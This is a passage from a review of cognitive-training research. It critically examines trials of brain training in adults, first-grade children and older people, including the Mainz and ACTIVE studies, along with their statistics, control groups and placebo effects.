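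The study is narrow because its choices have no correct answers, a limitation the company did not mention. Taking $20 today because the rent is due is not bad reasoning, and neither is disliking gambling. Impatience matters because it is associated with smoking and obesity, among other things, but a program could leave it unchanged and still improve calibration or the use of base rates, which Kable and colleagues did not test.

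### From a gain in ability to a gain in decisions

The trial was also small for the effect one should expect. Kable and colleagues calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.44 standard deviations. That figure fits a one-sided test, which looks for a change in only one direction. With the more usual two-sided test, the effect would have to be about 0.5 standard deviations to give the same chance of detection.

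Suppose that a program raises fluid intelligence by 0.12 standard deviations, about what Hardy and colleagues found on matrix puzzles, and that fluid intelligence has a correlation of 0.4 with scores on a decision test. If the whole correlation exists because intelligence improves decisions, the expected gain on the decision test is

0.12 × 0.4 = 0.048

or about 0.05 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d with a two-sided test at the usual 5% threshold, a trial needs roughly 15.7/d² people in each group. For d = 0.048, that is about 6,800 per group, or more than 100 times as many people as Kable and colleagues had. Adjusting for pretest scores would help. If these had a correlation of 0.7 with the final scores, about 3,500 people per group would be enough.

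The assumed correlation of 0.4 is probably generous, since it is above the range Stanovich and West reported for probabilistic and scientific reasoning. In Kable and colleagues' trial, the correlation between working memory and patience was 0.27. With a correlation of 0.2, the expected gain would fall to 0.024, and a trial would need about 27,000 people per group.

The most important assumption is that the correlation is causal. It would not be if, for example, good schooling improved both intelligence scores and decisions. *Decision-making competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2020) suggests that good decisions may also depend on motivation, emotion regulation and experience, which matrix puzzles are not designed to measure. The calculation also assumes that training raises intelligence itself and not just skill at the puzzles. If either assumption is wrong, the true gain will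 probably be smaller than 0.05.

It could also be larger, because the calculation ignores any other way training might help. A program that taught people to check their first answer could improve their decisions without making them more intelligent.

### Games combined with exercise and meditation

One trial reported much larger effects on decisions than this calculation would predict. In *Enhanced decision-making through multimodal training*, Zwilling, Daugherty and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 160 healthy adults (average age 24) to one of four programs, each with 48 sessions of 70 minutes over 16 weeks. The games came from *Mind Frontiers*, a set of seven adaptive tasks with a Wild West theme, including working-memory and analogy tasks. The active control group practised finding targets among distractors and spotting changes between two pictures.

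The researchers measured three parts of decision-making competence, which *Opposing associations between sedentary time and decision-making competence in young adults* describes in more detail:

- Value assessment covers ignoring sunk costs (money already spent that cannot be recovered) and giving consistent answers when the same problem is described in terms of gains or losses.
- Belief assessment covers judging risks in a way that obeys the rules of probability, and knowing what one's peers consider acceptable.
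- Information integration is the ability to apply a complex rule when choosing between options.

The table gives each group's advantage over the active control group in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05).

| Training | Value assessment | Belief assessment | Information integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise only | 0.00 | 0.73* | 0.47* |
| Exercise and games | 0.38* | 0.40* | 0.18 |
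| Exercise, games and meditation | 0.62* | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The results don't show that the games improved belief assessment or information integration. People who only exercised had the largest advantage, and the groups that also played games had smaller ones. These smaller advantages aren't evidence that the games did harm, because game time replaced exercise, and the exercise-and-games group had 28 exercise sessions instead of 48.

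Value assessment offers the best evidence for the games, since exercise alone had no effect on it. But no group played *Mind Frontiers* without exercising, so the trial did not measure the effect of the games alone. The active control group also got worse on all three measures. On value assessment, the exercise-and-games group rose by 0.07 points and the control group fell by 0.12, so most of the difference came from the control group's decline. Zwilling and colleagues repeated the analysis with the exercise group as the comparison and report consistent results, which partly addresses the concern about the control group's decline.

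The researchers' overall tests were highly significant, but they included each person's starting score among the predictors. People who start with high scores usually finish with high scores, so such a test can be significant even if the training made no difference. The comparisons in the table are more informative, but there are nine of them, so some could be significant by chance. The two significant results for exercise and games had p-values of 0.025 and 0.022, so neither would pass the stricter threshold of 0.017 that the researchers applied to their overall tests.

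Zwilling and colleagues think that better executive function, the control of attention and behaviour, may explain the gains. They measured it with a task that had people switch between attending to the colour, shape and size of objects. The exercise group improved on this task by 0.68 standard deviations relative to the controls. But before training, scores on the task correlated only 0.16 with belief assessment. By the same calculation as before, better switching would improve belief assessment by about 0.11 standard deviations, far less than the reported 0.73. Either exercise improved belief assessment in some other way, or much of the difference came from chance and the control group's decline.

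## Working-memory training in first-grade classrooms

Most of the trials described so far tested adults soon after training. The strongest recent evidence for far transfer comes from a trial that followed children for more than three years, starting when they were six or seven. *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children’s Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills* (Berger, Fehr and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, which built the training into ordinary lessons in Mainz, Germany. The trained children later did better on tests of geometry, pattern puzzles and self-control, and more of them went on to the most academic type of secondary school.

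### The Mainz trial

The trial covered 572 children in 31 first-grade classes. Within each school, the researchers randomly assigned whole classes to training (15 classes) or to a control group (16). The training classes spent one lesson a day for 25 consecutive school days on Cogmed, a commercial program that becomes harder as the child improves. Fetching the laptops and logging in took up part of each lesson, leaving about 30 minutes for practice, or around 12 hours in total. Eight of the ten tasks trained visuospatial memory, for example by having children recall a series of locations. The other two had them recall spoken digits.

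The control classes had their normal lessons, mostly maths and German, which the training classes missed. The trial therefore tested whether the training did more good than the lessons it replaced, which is a tougher test than a comparison with a passive control group. But the lessons were not the only difference between the groups, because each training class also had a research assistant who helped the teacher and supported the children, according to the appendix to another version of the paper (Berger, Fehr and colleagues, 2024).

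The children took tests before the training and again 4–5 weeks, 6 months and 12–13 months after it. The testers did not know which classes had trained. The tests used touchscreens so that the trained children's practice with a computer mouse would not help them. About 93% of the children were still in the study at the last test.

### Results over the following year

The trained children improved on a visuospatial memory test that differed from the training tasks, and kept an advantage of 0.40 to 0.46 standard deviations throughout the year. They also got better at recalling digits, but not at a harder verbal memory test. The table shows their advantage on the other tests in standard deviations, with "n.s." meaning not statistically significant.

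| Test | 4–5 weeks | 6 months | 12–13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | n.s. | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Pattern puzzles (Raven's) | n.s. | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Inhibitory control | n.s. | n.s. | 0.33 |
| Reading comprehension | n.s. | n.s. | 0.23 |
| Arithmetic | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. |
| Sustained attention | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. |

Inhibitory control is the ability to hold back an automatic response. In the last round of tests, the children had to press a button whenever they saw a car, train, ship or plane, but not when they saw a truck. Trucks were rare, so the children got used to pressing.

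The geometry test used only one kind of problem, in which children judged how many times a small shape would fit into a larger one. On the harder items, they had to rotate the small shape mentally and remember which parts of the large one they had already counted. Most of the training tasks require something fairly similar, so the common-elements theory could explain the gain. The pattern puzzles, the only measure of fluid intelligence, are also visual. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that a better score on them does not mean every aspect of fluid intelligence has improved.

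When the researchers corrected for the large number of tests, the results for geometry, pattern puzzles and inhibitory control remained significant, but the reading result did not. Under a stricter correction that treated all the non-memory tests as one group, the pattern-puzzle result was no longer significant either (p = 0.11 at the last test).

This probably explains why the published paper makes more cautious claims than the first version. In a working paper with the same title, Berger, Fehr and colleagues (2020) listed reading and self-regulation among the main gains and described them all as far transfer. The published abstract omits both and refers instead to "spillover effects". Teachers rated the trained children's self-regulation higher, but they knew which classes had trained. The estimates hardly changed between versions.

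### Entry to the academic track

German children move to secondary school at about age 10. In Mainz they can go to a *Gymnasium*, the academic track that usually leads to university, or to one of two less academic types of school. Three to four years after the training, the trained children were about 16 percentage points more likely to enter a *Gymnasium*.

This is a very large effect for 12 hours of practice. In the control group, 86% of children whose mothers had a university degree entered a *Gymnasium*, compared with 54% of the others, so the effect would equal half of that gap. The estimate is imprecise. After a correction for the small number of classes, its standard error is 7 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 29 points. Only 69% of the families reported their choice of school, although the share was almost the same in both groups.

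*Teaching Self-Regulation* (Schunk, Berger and colleagues, 2022) reports on another experiment in the same classes, in which five lessons taught children to imagine reaching a goal, identify what stood in their way and plan what to do about it. These lessons improved reading by 0.39 standard deviations after a year and also made children more likely to enter the academic track. They taught a strategy, so they are closer to rule training than to capacity training, and there were a fifth as many of them as in the memory program. Berger and colleagues adjusted their estimates for the other treatments, but separating the effects precisely is hard with 31 classes.

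### Why an effect might grow

The trained children did not do better on the pattern puzzles after 4–5 weeks, which suggests that the training did not immediately raise general ability. Berger and colleagues suggest instead that a small early advantage compounded through schooling. They draw on work by the economists Flavio Cunha and James Heckman, who argue that skills learned early make later skills easier to learn and later teaching more productive.

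Suppose the average child gains 20 points on a geometry test every six months, the standard deviation is 10 points, and a better working memory lets a trained child learn 10% more from each lesson. A month after the training, the trained child would be ahead by only a third of a point, or 0.03 standard deviations. The lead would be 2 points (0.2 standard deviations) after six months and 4 points (0.4) after a year. If knowing more geometry also makes new geometry easier to learn, the lead would grow faster.

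Reading gains might take time to appear because a first-grader who is still working out individual letters cannot make much use of a larger working memory. The added capacity may help later, when the child has to keep the start of a sentence in mind while reading the end. The researchers also trained whole classes, so children could have benefited from having more attentive classmates.

Compounding, in which children who learn more from each lesson pull further ahead over time, explains the geometry results better than some of the other results. It does not explain the advantage on pattern puzzles as well, because schools do not usually teach them and the advantage did not grow between six months and a year. Compounding should also have put the trained children ahead in arithmetic, which takes up about 70% of first-grade maths lessons, but it did not. One possible reason is that they had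 missed arithmetic lessons during the training. Another is that arithmetic depends less on visuospatial memory.

Berger and colleagues also estimate that better working memory accounts for roughly half to two-thirds of the gains in geometry, reading and pattern puzzles. But something else could have caused both the improvement in working memory and the other gains, as with the claim that near transfer produces far transfer in n-back players.

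Differences between teachers could also produce a growing effect. Children in these schools usually keep the same teacher for four years. If the training classes happened to have slightly better teachers, their lead would be small at first and increase every month. The significance tests allow for chance differences between classes, and better teachers should have improved arithmetic as well. This is therefore not the most likely explanation, but only a trial with many more classes could settle the question.

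Early gains don't always help children learn more later. In a field experiment with 1,540 children in 214 Indian preschools, four months of maths games produced lasting gains in the intuitive abilities the games exercised and immediate gains in symbolic maths. But the children who played them were no better at learning maths once they started school.

### The Melbourne trial

A Melbourne trial that Roberts and colleagues published in 2016 most directly challenges the Mainz results. It used the same program with children of the same age. The researchers screened 1,723 first-graders and selected 452 with low working memory. They randomly assigned half of them to 20–25 Cogmed sessions of 45 minutes at school, while the other half had their usual lessons.

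The trained children gained 0.43 standard deviations in visuospatial short-term memory after six months and 0.49 after a year, much like the children in Mainz, but the gain had disappeared by two years. They did no better than the control group in reading, spelling or maths at one or two years, and their maths scores were 3 points lower at two years (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 5.4). Roberts and colleagues recommended against offering the program to all children with low working memory. If better visuospatial memory were enough to make school learning build on itself, these children should have benefited.

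The trials' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Neither trial found a gain in ordinary arithmetic or maths, and the reading gain in Mainz was no longer statistically significant after correction. The Mainz geometry test measured skills that a general maths test may barely cover. The results conflict most on long-term success at school, since it is hard to see why training that does not improve reading, spelling or maths would get many more children into a *Gymnasium*.

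Low working memory is an obvious difference between the samples, but it probably doesn't explain the results. In Mainz, the quarter of children with the weakest working memory benefited about as much as the others, although that comparison involved only around 140 children.

The way the schools organised the training seems a better explanation. In Mainz the whole class trained together, so the teacher could resume lessons where the class had stopped. In Melbourne the researchers picked out individual children, who presumably missed lessons and had to catch up. Missing lessons could cancel out a small benefit from the training and might even explain the lower maths scores.

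### Comparing kinds of training

A much larger Swedish study by Nicholas Judd and Torkel Klingberg (2021) found effects on maths within weeks. According to Karolinska Institutet's *These cognitive exercises help children boost their math skills, study shows* (2021), more than 17,000 children aged six to eight used an app for 20 or 33 minutes a day over seven weeks. After a week of identical exercises, the app randomly assigned them to one of five training plans. All the children spent about half their time on a maths task, placing numbers on a line. The plans divided the rest differently among visuospatial working memory, reasoning about patterns, and mentally rotating shapes.

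All the groups improved at maths. Plans with more reasoning practice produced the largest gains, followed by those with more working-memory practice, and both did significantly better than rotation. Since the children had equal amounts of maths practice, this is good evidence that some kinds of cognitive training help with maths more than others do.

The study doesn't show how much the training exercises help, because every group trained and none did only the maths task. As Klingberg told PsyPost in *A massive psychology study has found that spatial cognition training can enhance* (2022), the researchers could only measure the benefit of one kind of training relative to another. With 17,000 children, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The study also had no long-term follow-up, so it can't show whether the gains grow, as they did in Mainz, or fade. Klingberg holds an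 unpaid post at the non-profit foundation that owns the app.

The results fit the other two trials if working-memory training has a small effect on maths that shows up most easily when children also practise maths. They also suggest that practising reasoning may help maths more than practising memory does.

### Attempts to repeat the result

No one appears to have directly replicated the Mainz trial. Berger and colleagues tried to run a second trial in Switzerland, but several schools or classes would take part only if they could be in the control group. The 2020 working paper describes two earlier trials that also replaced normal lessons with memory training. One found no gain in reading or maths, but by five months it had lost 60–70% of its participants. The other found a gain on one maths test after eight weeks but not on another. Neither followed children long enough to detect an effect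 that takes a year to appear.

A different program, in England, is the best example of what can happen when researchers repeat a promising school trial. Teaching assistants taught memory strategies, such as repeating each item and assigning it to a finger, to seven- and eight-year-olds who were behind in maths. In the first trial, trained children made the equivalent of three extra months' progress in maths, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Improving Working Memory*. A second trial, in 240 schools, tested a version that combined memory training with arithmetic. The foundation's *Improving Working Memory and Arithmetic* reports small gains in working memory and attention but no additional progress in number skills. Poor conditions may partly explain the failure, although a program for ordinary schools has to cope with some disruption. Covid disrupted scheduling, and the team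 was using a "train-the-trainer" model at scale for the first time, which sometimes left school staff confused.

Thomas Perry, an education researcher at the University of Warwick who took part in a review of more than 400 studies, told DW in *Brain training for school kids* (2025) that cognitive training tends to look impressive in research settings but much less so in classrooms. The Mainz trial is an exception because it took place in ordinary classrooms, but Perry thought its results needed confirmation from large trials with different schools and teachers.

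### From children to adults

Berger and colleagues chose first-graders partly because young brains are more adaptable, but youth alone doesn't seem to be enough for training to carry over to other skills. The Nuffield Foundation's *Brain training does not improve early number skills* describes a Sheffield study of four-year-olds in which training memory and other core thinking skills did not improve the children's maths, even though those with better thinking skills tended to be better at it.

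If the compounding explanation is right, it is another reason to expect smaller gains in adults. After training, first-graders go back to several hours of lessons a day, each building on the last, while an adult who finishes a month of brain training usually goes back to a familiar job, where a slightly better memory may not lead to much new learning. Adults studying something difficult might benefit more, and trials that test people only in the first few weeks would miss a slow effect. But the German teenagers in Watrin and colleagues' study were at school throughout their two years of training, and their fluid intelligence rose hardly more than the controls' did.

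The trials with children also provide little evidence about judgment. The closest outcome is inhibitory control, since people often need to hold back their first answer to a problem like the one about the bat and ball. But not pressing a button when a truck appears is very different from noticing that an intuitive answer is wrong. Berger and colleagues did measure the children's patience and willingness to take risks, but they left those results out of this study.

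## The ACTIVE trial of reasoning, memory and speed training in older adults

Training that does little for young people might still help older people by slowing the decline of their abilities. The best-known test of this idea is ACTIVE (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly), a large American trial that began in 1998. One of its three programs taught reasoning directly, and the researchers measured performance on everyday tasks as well as on abstract tests. In 2026, a 20-year follow-up linked a different program, which trained visual processing speed, to fewer diagnoses of dementia.

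### Three programs

The trial included 2,802 people aged 65 to 94, all living independently and without serious cognitive decline. Researchers at six sites randomly assigned them to reasoning training, memory training, speed-of-processing training or a control group that had no contact with the trainers, with about 700 people in each group. The trained groups had up to ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five to six weeks.

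The reasoning group learned strategies for finding the pattern in a series and working out what comes next. For example, in the series a c e g i, each step skips a letter, so the next item is k. The group also practised on everyday patterns such as a bus schedule. The memory group learned to sort word lists into categories and to form mental images to help them recall a text. Only about 10% of the training applied these skills to everyday problems (Willis, Tennstedt and colleagues, 2006, *Long-term Effects of Cognitive Training on Everyday Functional Outcomes in Older Adults*).

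The speed group practised on a computer and learned no strategies. NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026) describes the task. Participants first identified which of two objects had appeared in the centre of the screen, and the object appeared more briefly as they improved. They then did this while also detecting a second object towards the edge, whose position varied in later stages.

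Speed training is fairly pure capacity training. The memory and reasoning programs are closer to rule training because they taught explicit methods, but those methods were for remembering word lists and finding patterns in letter series, not for weighing evidence.

The researchers also tested booster sessions. They randomly chose about 60% of the people who had completed at least eight of the first ten sessions for up to four more sessions at 11 months and another four at 35 months.

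### Gains in the trained abilities

Each program improved the ability it trained. The table shows the advantage over the control group in standard deviations.

| Training | Ability tested | Right after training | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Memory | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Reasoning | Reasoning | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Speed | Speed | 1.46 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

These figures are probably larger than they would be in most other trials, because the researchers divided by the variation in a person's own scores between testings, which is usually smaller than the variation between people that most trials use. If scores at two testings correlate at 0.7, as the researchers assumed when planning the trial, the immediate reasoning gain of 0.48 would be about 0.26 on the usual scale.

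The tests also closely resembled the training. Two of the three reasoning tests asked people to continue a series of letters or words, which the reasoning group had practised. Much of the gain is therefore improvement on the trained task or, at most, near transfer.

The gains hardly spread to the other abilities. Right after training, each program had changed the two abilities it did not train by less than 0.05 standard deviations. After a year, speed-trained people assigned to booster sessions did slightly better on the reasoning tests than those without boosters (by 0.13 standard deviations), but this advantage had disappeared by the second year.

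Speed training had the largest effect on its own tests and almost none on reasoning. If it had increased a general capacity that reasoning depends on, reasoning scores should have risen at least a little.

### Everyday tasks

The researchers measured everyday functioning partly by watching participants do practical tasks. Tests of everyday problem-solving included making change and finding information on a medicine label. Tests of everyday speed included looking up a telephone number and reacting to road signs. Participants also rated how much difficulty they had with activities such as preparing meals, shopping and managing their finances.

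After two years, none of the programs had improved any of these measures. Reasoning training had an effect of –0.03 on everyday problem-solving, the outcome closest to practical reasoning. The researchers pointed out that most participants still managed well, so there was little decline for training to prevent. This explains the ratings of difficulty better than the problem-solving tests, where scores could evidently still rise, since 23% of the controls improved reliably over the two years.

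After five years, the reasoning group reported less difficulty with daily activities than the controls did. Willis and colleagues put the effect at 0.29 standard deviations (99% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.55). The effects of speed training (0.26) and memory training (0.20) were not significant. On the performance tests, Willis and colleagues report only one significant gain, a 0.30 standard deviation improvement in everyday speed from the speed booster sessions. None of the booster sessions improved everyday problem-solving.

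Transfer from the trained abilities doesn't easily explain the self-ratings. The three programs improved different abilities but had about the same effect on reported difficulty. Something they had in common, such as encouragement from the trainers or a belief that the training had worked, would be a simpler explanation. *Educating the Brain to Avoid Dementia* notes that people who take memory courses often report fewer memory complaints, and that these subjective gains can be about as large as the objective ones.

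Willis and colleagues left out a control group with social contact because earlier studies had found that such groups improved no more than people with no contact. But according to Fagan's *The ACTIVE Trial*, they later suggested that research on self-reported difficulty should include some kind of placebo control.

The ten-year follow-up, *Ten-year effects of the advanced cognitive training for independent and vital elderly* (2014), had similar results. Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026) write in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* that, at ten years, the reasoning and speed groups were still ahead in the abilities they had trained, and trained participants reported less disability in daily life. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence Up To 20 Years* (2026), all three groups also had better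 everyday functioning. The memory group is unusual because it benefited in daily life even though Coe and colleagues do not list its memory gain among those that lasted.

Car crashes are a more objective outcome. The speed and reasoning groups caused fewer collisions than the controls over six years, and Coe and colleagues cite this as a benefit of speed training. But Souders and colleagues point out that the trained drivers were in more collisions that were not their fault, so their total was no lower. Safer driving should have reduced the total, unless the trained drivers also drove more.

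### Dementia diagnoses over 20 years

Coe and colleagues linked the trial's data to claims from Medicare, the American public health insurance program for people aged 65 and over. This let them follow people who had dropped out of the trial and use diagnoses from ordinary medical care rather than the researchers' own tests. Their sample was 2,021 people, 72% of the original participants. Most of the others had private Medicare plans, which do not provide complete claims data.

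They report hazard ratios. The hazard is the rate at which people without a dementia diagnosis receive one. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 undiagnosed people in a control group are diagnosed in one year, compared with 30 of every 1,000 in a trained group. The hazard ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

The table shows the main results, with hazard ratios adjusted for age, health, education and test scores at the start.

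| Group | Received a diagnosis | Hazard ratio against controls (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 48.7% | – |
| Memory, all | 44.8% | 0.85 (0.70–1.02) |
| Reasoning, all | 44.4% | 0.88 (0.73–1.07) |
| Speed, all | 43.6% | 0.87 (0.72–1.05) |
| Memory with boosters | 45.4% | 0.86 (0.68–1.07) |
| Reasoning with boosters | 45.1% | 0.83 (0.66–1.04) |
| Speed with boosters | 39.8% | 0.75 (0.59–0.95) |
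| Speed without boosters | 45.8% | 1.01 (0.81–1.27) |

Only speed training with boosters had a significant effect on dementia diagnoses. Johns Hopkins Medicine describes it as a 25% reduction in incidence, which is the rate of new diagnoses among people who did not yet have one. The share of people who were ever diagnosed was 40% in this group and 49% among the controls, a relative reduction of about 18%.

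Michael Marsiske, one of the trial's principal investigators, said that such a lasting effect had "seemed implausible" because people with boosters had 18 sessions at most, according to Pease in *Decades later, brain training lowers dementia risk*. But there was some earlier evidence for it. *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population* cites a ten-year analysis in which speed training as a whole had a hazard ratio of 0.71 for dementia. The result was only just significant (95% interval 0.50 to 0.998). The analysis also relied on interviews and performance tests to identify dementia, so training that improved test scores could have affected who was counted as having it.

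### Objections to the dementia result

Baptiste Leurent, a medical statistician at University College London, called the evidence "questionable" in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia* (2026). His main objection is that only the comparisons between each whole training group and the controls were fully randomised, and none of the three was significant.

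The comparison behind the headline is less fair because only people who had completed most of the initial training could receive boosters, while the control group includes everyone, even people who would have dropped out of training. Leurent suspects that the people excluded from boosters were in poorer health, and the study's figures support him. Among trained people, 52% of those who did not qualify for boosters were later diagnosed with dementia, compared with 43% of those who qualified.

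But this bias is probably small, because few people failed to qualify. Excluding them lowers the share of the speed group with a diagnosis from 43.6% to 42.4%. A similar exclusion among the controls would have narrowed the nine-point gap by only about one point.

Coe and colleagues reply that they also compared people who received boosters with people who qualified but did not get them. This is the fairest test of the boosters because people were assigned to the two groups at random. For speed training, the hazard ratio was 0.81, with a confidence interval of 0.66 to 1.00, which is still encouraging but right at the limit of statistical significance.

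A more serious problem is that the researchers made six subgroup comparisons with the controls and did not correct for multiple comparisons. The interval for speed training with boosters implies a p-value of about 0.02, but the usual correction for six comparisons would require one below 0.008. Willis and colleagues had used 99% intervals in the five-year paper to allow for multiple comparisons. A 99% interval here would run from about 0.55 to 1.03, and the result would not be significant.

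Coe and colleagues acknowledge that a trial with so many publications may produce false positives, but they consider the risk low because their paper is the first to use Medicare claims. Their reasoning addresses the number of papers but not the number of comparisons within their own.

Their preregistration, the public plan they filed for the study, also left out the boosters. They say this was inadvertent and that boosters were part of the trial's design from the beginning. This is believable, since the earlier papers analysed boosters too. Still, a preregistration is meant to commit researchers to particular analyses before they see the results, and nobody could tell from the trial's design which comparison this team would treat as the main one.

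It is also unclear whether speed training did better than the other programs. Coe and colleagues suggest that it worked because it adapted to each person's performance and built an automatic skill, while the other programs taught strategies that people had to apply deliberately. But the ratios for reasoning and memory with boosters were 0.83 and 0.86, and their intervals overlap heavily with the one for speed. Before adjustment, the result for reasoning with boosters was also significant (0.79, interval 0.63 to 0.98). Any explanation also has to account for why people who did speed training without boosters had the same risk as the controls. If a few extra sessions cut the risk by a quarter, the first ten should have had some effect.

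The control group's lack of contact with trainers matters less for dementia diagnoses than for self-ratings, because encouragement is unlikely to prevent dementia years later, though it could conceivably affect who seeks a diagnosis. Susan Kohlhaas of Alzheimer's Research UK told the Science Media Centre that the study does not show that brain training can prevent dementia, because researchers cannot tell from health records whether the training changed the underlying diseases. Karlene Ball, one of the researchers, owns stock in Posit Science, which sells the speed training.

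The result is a good reason to run another trial, but it is too fragile to establish that speed training delays dementia.

### Dementia and better reasoning

If the training does delay dementia, it also protects people's judgment for longer, because dementia eventually destroys the ability to manage money or follow an argument. That could matter more to them than any gain on a reasoning test.

But preventing dementia would preserve people's reasoning skills, not improve them or correct habits such as ignoring base rates. The ACTIVE data also give little reason to think that speed training would reduce dementia risk by improving reasoning, since the speed group's reasoning scores barely changed. The reasoning group improved on reasoning tests but had no significant reduction in dementia diagnoses after adjustment.

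ACTIVE did not test calibration, confirmation bias or the use of base rates. Its closest measure was everyday problem-solving, where the reasoning group gained nothing in the first two years. Gross, Rebok and Boot, two of whom also worked on the 2026 study, accept in *Novel findings two decades following cognitive training* (2019) that cognitive training usually fails to transfer to untrained abilities or everyday functioning. They list credit scores among the long-term outcomes of interest. Credit scores would reflect decisions more than a dementia diagnosis does, although they also depend heavily on income and luck.

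### The PACT trial

A larger trial of speed training, Preventing Alzheimer's with Cognitive Training (PACT), is under way. It began at the University of South Florida in 2020 and has enrolled 7,600 people aged 65 or over. According to Veeva's *preventing alzheimers with cognitive training*, the trial assigns half of them to speed training and half to an active control group. Participants are asked to complete 25 sessions, then ten more after one year and another ten after two.

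This design avoids several of ACTIVE's problems. The controls also do an activity, and boosters are planned for everyone, so the main comparison does not depend on who completed the early sessions. The researchers will use medical evaluations to identify dementia and mild cognitive impairment three years after enrolment (University of South Florida, 2021). Three years is a short time to detect a delay in dementia, but counting milder impairment should provide more cases.

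PACT has no results yet. The trial should end in January 2028, with the first results published by that autumn (Cimitile, *Largest clinical trial using brain training to reduce dementia receives $2.8 million*).

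## Control groups, expectations and practice on the tests

ACTIVE compared trained people with people who were given no activity, while the PACT trial gives its control group another activity. The choice matters because people can score higher on a reasoning test without reasoning any better, and each kind of control group rules out only some of the other explanations for a higher score.

### Gains without transfer

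One such reason is practice on the test itself. Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) measured this in *No Effect of Expectancy on Visuospatial Attention*. In their test, a triangle appears among 23 other shapes for about a fiftieth of a second, and the participant reports where it was. All 140 participants took the test after playing a video game for about 10 minutes, but 77 of them had also taken it before playing. Those 77 did better on the final test, mainly at spotting triangles near the centre of the screen. The difference cannot have come from the game, because everyone had played the same one.

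Scores can also rise through regression to the mean. A test score depends partly on luck, so people who do badly once tend to do less badly the next time. Suppose researchers recruit people who scored 10 points below average on a test, and scores at two sittings correlate at 0.7. Even without training, the group should average only about 7 points below the overall average at the second sitting. Gobet and Sala (2023), in *Cognitive Training*, point out that this can make training seem to help weak performers most, since those with the lowest starting scores show the largest gains.

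A randomly assigned passive control group accounts for practice on the tests and for regression to the mean, because its members are as likely as the training group to have scored low by chance on the first test. It doesn't remove differences in effort and expectation, so researchers use active control groups.

Neither kind of control group removes the effect of strategies that suit the test. Gobet and Sala describe an experiment in which people did better at n-back training after researchers told them to use a visualisation strategy. In a follow-up, the strategy also improved some scores on new n-back tasks, but not on working-memory tasks with a different structure. People who had learned the strategy could therefore outscore either kind of control group on a new n-back task without having a larger working memory.

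Whether training appears to have an effect can depend on the control group. In an invented example, three groups average 50 on a puzzle test, with a standard deviation of 10. A month later, the trained group averages 55, the passive control group 52 and the active control group 55. The effect of training is 0.3 standard deviations compared with the passive group and zero compared with the active group. The table shows two explanations, in points gained, that fit these scores equally well.

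| Explanation | Source of gain | Trained | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither activity improves reasoning | Repeating the test | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | Effort and expectation | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| | Better reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both activities improve reasoning | Repeating the test | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | Effort and expectation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Better reasoning | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Critics of brain training tend to assume the first explanation and defenders the second. To choose between them, researchers need to know what participants expected and which skills the control activity exercised.

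### Matching expectations

Even when a trained group beats an active control group, expectation may be the reason. Boot, Simons and colleagues (2013), in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology*, argue that researchers can credit the training only if both groups expected the same improvement. Researchers can arrange this fairly easily in a drug trial by giving the control group an identical-looking pill without the active ingredient. But people who have spent hours on a training program always know what they practised, as Simons explained in the Association for Psychological Science's *Placebo Effect Largely Ignored in Psychological Intervention Studies*.

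The groups must expect similar improvement on each test, not just overall. People who practise a fast shooting game may expect sharper vision but no better memory, while people who play Tetris may expect to get better at rotating shapes. If each group improves most on the test that resembles its game, the results look like specific transfer, but differences in expectation would produce the same pattern.

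Boot and colleagues showed people different video games and asked what they thought playing them would improve. According to Popular Science's *The Major Flaw In Brain Training Studies* (2013), those who watched *Unreal Tournament*, a shooting game, were more likely to expect better visual processing than those who watched *The Sims* or *Tetris*. These expectations matched the improvements researchers had reported in training studies.

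The match shows that expectation could explain the published results, but it doesn't prove that it does. If shooting games do improve vision, people might guess this from watching one, and their beliefs would also match the results. Boot and colleagues therefore recommend measuring expectations and using other experimental designs. For example, before the final tests, researchers could ask both groups how much they expect to improve on each test. If the answers are the same, expectation is an unlikely explanation for a difference between the groups.

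Similar beliefs across groups seem achievable in practice. In *Cognitive Flexibility Training*, a trial with older adults that used active controls, most participants assumed they were in the experimental group. The researchers suspected that this made people try harder on the final tests. Extra effort would inflate improvement from pretest to post-test, but it would not create a difference between groups that shared the belief equally.

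### The flyer experiment

In 2016 Cyrus Foroughi and his colleagues at George Mason University tried to produce a placebo effect. They put up two flyers on campus. One advertised a study of "brain training & cognitive enhancement", while the other mentioned only the research credits students could earn, according to George Mason University's *Positive Results From Brain Training Programs May Stem From Placebo Effects*. The first flyer also stated that numerous studies had shown working-memory training could increase fluid intelligence.

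Jarrett (2016) reports in *Are the benefits of brain training no more than a placebo effect?* that fifty people who had answered either the suggestive flyer or the neutral one took intelligence tests, spent an hour on the dual n-back, and took more intelligence tests the next day. Only those who had answered the suggestive flyer improved, although both groups had done equally well at the n-back. The improvement was equivalent to 5 to 10 IQ points, according to Cosmos' *Is brain training a sham?*. That is more than the three to four points that Au and colleagues' 2015 meta-analysis attributed to weeks of training.

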